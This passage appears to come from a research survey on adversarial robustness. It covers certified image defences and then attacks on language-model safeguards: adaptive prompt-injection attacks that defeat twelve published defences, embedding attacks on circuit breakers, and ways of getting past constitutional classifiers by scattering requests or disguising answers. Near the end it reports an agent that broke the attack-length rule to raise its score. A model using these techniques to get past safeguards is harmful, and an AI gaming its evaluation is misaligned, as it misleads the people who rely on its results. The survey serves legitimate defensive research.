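Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, combines IBP with adversarial training. They first train a teacher network on PGD attacks. They then train a student of the same design to give the same outputs on attacked images as the teacher gives on the clean originals, while an IBP term keeps the student's intervals narrow. The table compares their results on CIFAR-10 with those of two other networks.

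| Network | Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Its teacher | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | About 0% |
| AD-CERT | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Its teacher | 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
| SortNet (2022) | 8/255 | 54.84% | – | 40.39% |
| Record network of Bartoldson and colleagues | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | – |

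At 8/255, AD-CERT's true robust accuracy must lie between 35.84% and 36.69%, so a better attack could lower the measured score by at most 0.85 percentage points. The teachers' true robustness is much less certain. They scored zero because the verifier could not verify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, which does not prove that those images are vulnerable.

At 8/255, the student's clean accuracy was 20 points lower than its teacher's, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was only about five points lower. The gap between the student and the record network, Bartoldson's, is much wider. Certification explains only part of that gap, because Bartoldson's network is also far larger and was trained on hundreds of millions of generated images.

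Certified accuracy has improved slowly at this budget. Gowal's team reached 32.04% in 2018, and AD-CERT's 35.84% is the highest among networks built from ReLUs, the standard neurons that replace negative values with zero. SortNet does better with neurons that measure the largest difference between their inputs and a stored pattern, so a neuron's output can't change by more than the largest change in its inputs. At 2/255, however, SortNet certifies 56.94%, about eight points less than AD-CERT.

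Melis and colleagues also varied the weight of the IBP term on Tiny ImageNet. As they lowered it, clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack rose steadily. Certified accuracy rose at first, then dropped sharply once the intervals became too wide.

For each batch, AD-CERT requires the computation of both PGD training and IBP, plus one forward pass through the teacher. With ten attack steps, that is about 30 units by the earlier count, compared with 23 for adversarial training and three for ordinary training. The teacher must also be trained beforehand. Once trained, AD-CERT needs only one forward pass per prediction and no noisy copies. By contrast, training on noisy images for smoothing takes about as much computation as ordinary training, but each prediction takes 100 to 100,000 passes.

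#### Certificates for Euclidean changes

A third type of certificate limits the network's Lipschitz constant, the measure of smoothness in Bubeck and Sellke's law. If a two-class network has a constant of 1 and scores an image 0.8 above the boundary, no change to the image smaller than 0.8 can alter its answer. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a bound for the whole network, but constants even slightly above 1 compound, so twenty layers with a constant of 1.1 each give a bound of 6.7.

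In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) keep this product at 1 with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. They also replace convolutions with operations that shift parts of the image sideways. They proved that among filters that act on a single channel and wrap around its edges, only shifts, with or without a change of sign, preserve all distances.

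Most earlier Lipschitz networks had 32 million parameters or fewer and gained little from further growth. LipNeXt has one to two billion parameters on ImageNet and kept improving with size. At a Euclidean radius of 1, it raised certified accuracy by up to eight percentage points over the earlier networks. Its certificates are proofs with no sampling error, but they cover only input changes measured by Euclidean distance.

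Smoothing has also improved. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75, and 32.7% on ImageNet at 1.5. Two of its other figures, both at a radius of 2.0, need checking: 8.52% with noise of 0.25 and 12.5% with noise of 0.5. With 100,000 copies, Cohen's procedure can't certify radii above about 0.95 at the lower noise level or 1.91 at the higher one, so these two results would need a different certificate or more copies.

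Other work aims to reduce the computation. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes a method that runs 9 to 12 times faster than certified systems that use diffusion models, although those systems have higher certified accuracy on ImageNet. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification on two small computers, using up to 100,000 samples on an NVIDIA Jetson board and 10,000 on a Raspberry Pi.

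### Certificates for language models

A certificate for text needs a different bound, because replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The certificate for erase-and-check, a 2023 defence, covers attacks that add up to a set number of tokens to a harmful request. The defence uses a safety filter, which is a separate classifier that labels prompts as harmful or safe.

In the simplest version, the attacker may add up to 20 tokens to the end of a request. The defence runs a filter on the full prompt, then removes the last token and runs the filter again, until it has removed 20 tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of the 21 versions. One of these versions is the original request, so if the filter recognises that request as harmful, adding up to 20 tokens to the end cannot get it through.

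The number of checks grows quickly if the attacker may insert tokens anywhere. For a 50-token prompt with up to three inserted tokens, there are 20,876 sets of tokens to remove. Each check could also wrongly reject a harmless prompt. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would reject 19% of harmless prompts.

The proof covers only harmful requests that the filter already recognises, and only if the attack leaves their original words intact. It does not cover attacks that rephrase the request, translate it or spread it over several messages. The certificate also applies only to the filter's decision, not to what the language model would write.

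### Whether the certified set matters

The main argument for certificates is that no future attack can lower a correctly computed certified accuracy at the same budget. Certificates can also expose faulty attacks. If the robust accuracy measured under an attack is lower than the certified accuracy, either the attack exceeded the budget or the certificate is wrong. The faulty attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere", which exceeded its budget tenfold, would probably have failed this check if it had been run on a network with a certificate.

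The main objection to these certificates is that real attackers don't have to stay within the bound, and most of the attacks in held-out tests lie outside it. A certificate also proves only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. An attacker who makes a larger change could produce an image that the model misclassifies with a large certified radius.

The bound can also include changes it should exclude, such as the 8/255 changes that made some of Bartoldson's test images unrecognisable to people. A classifier with a perfect certificate at 8/255 would have to keep the original label on such images.

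Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, argue that many applications only need the risk of failure to stay below an acceptable level, rather than a worst-case guarantee. They measure the probability that an answer remains correct under random changes. In their comparison of 229 models, adversarial training usually improved this probability more than methods designed for it, but those methods kept higher clean accuracy.

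This measure suits sensor noise and other accidents better than deliberate attacks, because random changes seldom include the harmful ones that an attacker looks for. Smoothing partly connects the two approaches. A base classifier that fails on 10% of noisy copies looks unreliable by the probabilistic measure, but a majority vote over its predictions on those copies gives a worst-case guarantee, though only for small Euclidean changes.

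The practical usefulness of a certificate therefore depends on whether anything forces the attacker to stay within its bound. For images, the usual constraint is that a person might notice a larger change, which offers little protection when software processes the images without human review. Even if the attacker stays within a bound of 8/255, the best network in the table has no guarantee on about 60% of images.

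## Adaptive attackers against language-model defences

Researchers have no agreed limit on what an attacker may type into a language model. For image classifiers, they set a perturbation budget, which limits how far an attacker may alter a picture, because the right answer depends on the picture. Someone who replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog has not fooled the classifier. Jailbreaks don't have to stay close to an original input. A chatbot should not explain how to make a nerve agent whatever the user writes, so any text is a legitimate attack. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that robustness is harder to define, achieve and measure for language models than it was for images, where researchers have still not achieved it.

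Attackers who have a language model's weights can also retrain it until it complies with harmful requests. This is a real threat because the attacker wants dangerous knowledge that the model already holds and doesn't mind damaging its other abilities. Retraining an image classifier this way would be pointless, since anyone can train a classifier to give wrong answers.

It is also harder to tell whether an attack on a language model has succeeded. Anyone can check whether a classifier mislabelled an image, but people disagree about which answers are harmful, and non-experts can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Researchers first searched answers for set phrases and now mostly use a second language model as a judge. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. Attackers can also fool the judges. A defence that screens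 answers with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly because both models miss the same harmful answers. Evaluators must also check that the defended model is still useful, because a model can block every attack by refusing all requests.

Prompt injections are easier to score. If the planted instructions tell an agent to send an email, a program can check whether the agent sent it. But the test needs a simulated workplace with tools, files and messages, and adding new tasks to it takes a lot of work.

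Attackers have no reliable way to search automatically for text that defeats a language model, because gradients are a poor guide to which tokens to replace. People still often find stronger attacks on chatbots than algorithms do, which is not the case for image classifiers. This weakens a check used in image research, where an attack should always succeed if there is no limit on how much it can change the input. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) points out that automated text attacks often fail even with no limit and no added defence. When such an attack fails against a defended model, the failure may therefore not be evidence that the defence works.

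### Whether to study simpler problems

Schwinn and colleagues propose splitting the problem into measurable parts. One test could cover a narrow failure, such as producing slurs, which a simple program can detect without a judge. Another could use a model trained to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. Because a working input is known to exist, failure to find one would always show a weakness in the attack. The adversarial examples that Zimmermann and colleagues planted in image classifiers provide the same kind of check.

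They also want academics to work mainly on open models and shared leaderboards. Companies often change their hosted models without notice, so nobody can repeat earlier experiments or tell whether a model has become more robust or has just gained a new filter. Companies could partly solve this by guaranteeing researchers access to fixed versions for a set period.

The main risk is that narrow tests will miss important attacks. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that simple rewordings of harmful requests have jailbroken most leading models, and that people rather than algorithms discovered this. A defence could pass the slur test and the hidden-key test and still fail against such a rewording.

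Other researchers welcome the move to unrestricted attackers because limits on how much an attacker could change an image were only a stand-in for real security problems. Rando and colleagues agree that demonstrating a real weakness is valuable even when nobody can define harm exactly. But for scientific understanding, they also favour narrow, formal problems on which researchers can compare results. If the field can't solve those, they see little hope of it solving the broader ones.

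### Twelve published defences

Researchers test most new defences for language models against either a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose search that uses little computation. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to twelve published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

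The team chose defences from four families and selected the attack most likely to work against each. The attacks included gradient search, an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and a competition for human attackers. The threat models ranged from full access to the model's weights to seeing only its outputs. The team assumed that attackers had plenty of computation, because they were testing whether each defence works, not how much computation it takes to break. They also checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that these had not merely exploited flaws in the scoring.

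| Family | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra instructions mark the trusted text, repeat it or tell the model to refuse | Spotlighting 99%, Prompt Sandwiching 95%, RPO 98% |
| Training on known attacks | The developer retrains the model on examples of attacks or harmful answers | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Filters | A separate classifier looks for attacks | Protect AI 90%, PromptGuard 94%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
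| Secret knowledge | A hidden test checks whether the input has redirected the model | Data Sentinel over 80%, MELON 95% |

These figures come from different benchmarks and models, so comparing them does not show which defence is stronger. The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on a task that the attacker substituted for the user's.

Attackers can succeed more often by adapting to a defence, as tests of MELON showed. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action both times. On one model, a search for attacks succeeded in 76% of cases without information about this design and in 95% with it.

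For eight of the defences, the team used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles messages, calendars and travel bookings. They ran the attacks on 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The table gives results for seven defences added to two models. "Useful work" is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed when it was not under attack.

| Added defence | Useful work, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini |
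|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, while the adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time. Any defence tested on that model with only the fixed attack would therefore have scored perfectly, even if it did nothing.

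PIGuard resisted the search best on Gemini, but it also cut useful work from 74% to 39%. Some of its apparent robustness may come from blocking too much, so a version with fewer false alarms might stop fewer attacks.

GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack than the other models. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness. This fits the results on Gemini, but on GPT-5 Mini Spotlighting reduced the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. They expect that a larger attack budget would also defeat GPT-5 Mini. The search ran only once on each combination and its results varied a lot between runs, so repeating it would be an easy check.

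Although the team assumed ample computation, successful searches made a median of only 13 to 110 queries before their first success, depending on the model and defence. The limit was 800 queries. However, the searches received the filters' confidence scores, which an online service could hide.

#### The human attackers

More than 500 people took part in the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but did not know which model they faced or whether it had a defence.

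People and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. People collectively succeeded in all 29, and the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, because many of them attempted each scenario and the search had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search outperformed the other two. The search was therefore about as good as a strong individual, but it missed attacks that the group found.

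Some defences made successful attacks much rarer but did not stop them all. In a challenge using Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% succeeded against the MELON defence. If each attempt had an independent 0.4% chance, an attacker who made 500 attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The lower rate therefore helps most where the defender limits the number of attempts.

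#### Defences that plan before reading

The study left out an important group of defences, including CaMeL, in which the agent decides on its actions before it reads any untrusted text. A planted instruction can't add an action to a plan that is already fixed, so the attacks would certainly have failed in most of the chosen scenarios.

This protection resembles a certificate because it follows from the system's design and doesn't depend on a model recognising attacks. It also restricts what the agent can do. For example, an agent asked to "do whatever this email asks" can't settle its plan before reading the email. Nasr and colleagues note that these defences suit only some tasks and reduce usefulness, and they recommend testing them on tasks where the plan has to depend on the untrusted text. Their results show that twelve defences failed, which doesn't prove that every defence against prompt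 injection must fail.

### The circuit-breaker case

Some researchers expect jailbreaks to be easier to stop than adversarial images, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs in every context, whereas an image classifier has to recognise a cat when there is one and not otherwise. Rando and colleagues reply that the same harmful knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can collect it through a series of harmless-looking questions.

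Circuit breakers try to stop harmful outputs directly. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, retrained language models so that the internal states that normally lead to a harmful answer no longer do so. Unlike latent adversarial training, this requires no attack during training. The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = c_s\,\max\big(0,\ \cos(r(x_s),\, r'(x_s))\big) + c_r\,\|r(x_r) - r'(x_r)\|_2$$

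Here r(x) is the list of numbers the original model produces internally when it processes the text x, and r′(x) is the corresponding list in the retrained model. The first part uses harmful texts, x_s, and falls to zero when the two lists are at right angles to each other. The second part uses ordinary conversations, x_r, and penalises any difference between the two lists. Training starts with all the weight on the first part and ends with equal weight on both.

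In the first tests, the average rate of compliance with harmful requests, across nine kinds of attack and a test with no attack, fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and from 38.1% to 3.8% for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. Scores on a standard test of conversation barely changed. One of the attacks, which could alter the embeddings by any amount, succeeded only 15.7% of the time against the Mistral model and 9.6% against the Llama model.

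Those two figures looked suspiciously low, because an unlimited attack that can make gradual changes should nearly always succeed. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the test with the original code and models. Improving how the attack updates the embeddings and where it starts raised its success rates to 57.2% and 51.7%. When they also collected 20 answers per request during the attack and counted a success if any of them was harmful, both rates rose to 100%.

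The final step changed the definition of success as well as the attack, so the 100% figure doesn't mean the defence failed on every answer. But an attacker who runs the model privately can generate as many answers as they like and keep the best, so counting repeated attempts is appropriate.

This threat model matters mainly for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can alter the embeddings, but a customer of an online service can't, because the service accepts text and converts it to embeddings itself. Zou and colleagues themselves called the embedding attack unrealistically strong. Schwinn and Geisler agree that it is not a realistic test of models behind a company's interface, but recommend it as a check on the evaluation.

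The same attack also reached a 100% success rate against three other models, including the safety-trained Llama 2 chat model, so the weakness is not unique to circuit breakers. Circuit breakers later failed under a more realistic threat model too. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack changed only the text of the request and succeeded every time against them on HarmBench's harmful requests. The first re-test alone had not shown whether circuit breakers could protect hosted models.

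### Classifiers around deployed models

The best evidence for defenders comes from systems that surround a model with classifiers and aim only to block a small set of very dangerous requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes such a system at Anthropic, which blocks dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is based on a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content that allows explaining school chemistry, for example, but not purifying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote example questions and answers for each category, along with translations, rewordings and jailbreak attempts, and the team trained two classifiers on these examples. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

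Some language-model defences aim to prevent universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. A beginner trying to make a weapon would need correct help with many steps, so one correct answer should help them much less than a method that works reliably.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype defence and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answers with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. When the team required detail similar to the unprotected model's, nobody got more than six. One attempt seemed at first to have succeeded, but a software error had let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier raised an alarm. A real attacker could have used this error.

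This prototype refused far too many harmless requests for practical use. The team then built a less restrictive version to block requests about chemical weapons and tested it with automated attacks left out of its training. It refused more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. On real traffic, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the system took 23.7% more computation. The thousands of hours of human testing were done on the prototype, so there is much weaker evidence that the practical version is robust.

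#### The 2026 successor

Later attacks on classifiers of this type did produce universal jailbreaks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report two main weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful request across harmless-looking text, or get the model to disguise its answer so that the output classifier, which could not see the question, did not recognise it as harmful.

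Both tricks can make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Under one such attack its accuracy fell to 32.3%, little better than guessing among four options. Under another it fell only to 49%, which suggests that attackers might find versions that reduce accuracy less.

The main remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. The team then added a smaller classifier that checks every exchange first and passes only suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to the exchange classifier. Many false alarms from the smaller classifier are acceptable because each leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

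The table compares three versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Computation is shown relative to the exchange classifier, which is set at 100.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
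| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 67 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 100 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 19 |

These counts are small. If the first two systems were equally vulnerable, chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, although the team thinks this made little difference. The time needed to find an attack also favours the exchange classifier. Four attacks on the older system obtained answers to all the questions with at least half the detail, after an average of 27 hours' work by the attackers' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did this, and it took 100 hours.

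The final system replaces the small first classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to internal numbers the protected model already computes, so the probe needs almost no extra computation. If the probe detects something suspicious, a larger classifier examines the exchange and the system combines both scores. In tests on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges and used less than a fortieth of the exchange classifier's computation, which would be about 4% of what the older pair of classifiers needed. If the older pair added roughly 24% to the computation of running the model, as in 2025, the new system would add about 1%.

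People spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final system. No attack got it to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. Cunningham and colleagues report that the final system had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities of any they tested.

No one in the paid testing programme found a universal jailbreak with full detail for the two-stage version without the probe, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Limits on who takes part in such a programme, and for how long, can therefore make a system look safer than it is. Anthropic designed, tested and reported on all these systems itself.

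#### Why these results differ from the twelve failures

The classifiers did much better than the four filters that Nasr and colleagues broke, but the two studies used different standards for a successful attack. In the AgentDojo tests, an attacker succeeded by causing one unwanted action. Against Anthropic's classifiers, a method counted as a high-risk vulnerability only if it got detailed answers to at least six of eight questions. An attack that got four would not appear in the table, although some of those answers could still be dangerous.

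Anthropic's task was also narrower. Questions about weapons of mass destruction are rare in ordinary use, so a classifier can block the whole topic with little inconvenience to most users. Prompt injections are harder to separate from legitimate text. A note asking an agent to email a colleague may be part of the job or an attack, depending on who wrote it and what the user wants. The weapons classifier's low refusal rate therefore doesn't imply that a filter for injected instructions could do as well.

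Rando and colleagues accept that layers of protection have clear benefits, but object that outsiders cannot rigorously test complex and secret systems. They also distinguish reducing failures on average from being secure against the worst case. There is good evidence that the classifiers reduce failures on average. The classifiers have also raised the effort needed for a universal jailbreak to tens of hours or more, which should deter many attackers. How well they protect against a well-funded group depends on the group's time and expertise, and on whether the company notices repeated attempts.

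### When agents design the attacks

*Claudini* shows that language-model agents can now devise attack algorithms stronger than the published ones on their own (*Claudini* (2026)).

*Claudini* therefore proposes such attacks as the minimum test for any new defence. Schwinn and colleagues feared that few outsiders would have the time or money to re-test language-model defences. The agents could solve this problem, because a defence's developers could run them before publication and reviewers could repeat the test.

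The agents need the model's weights and a score to optimise, so outsiders can use them on open-weight models but not on a system like Anthropic's. A company would have to run the test itself or give evaluators access. The defence also has to run, and getting it to run was often the obstacle for the agents in AutoAdvExBench.

Agents can also cheat. In one run, after running out of real improvements, an agent exceeded the permitted attack length and searched for lucky random starting points. This improved its training score but not its results on new targets. Evaluators therefore need test cases that the agent never sees and a separate program that checks every attack against the original rules.

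Surviving such a test would still be weak evidence of security, because the agents mostly recombined published methods and human attackers still find weaknesses that automated searches miss. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies also hire human attackers and tell them exactly how the defence works. They suggest that academics who design a defence try to break it by hand before publishing it, and release it in a form that others can easily attack.
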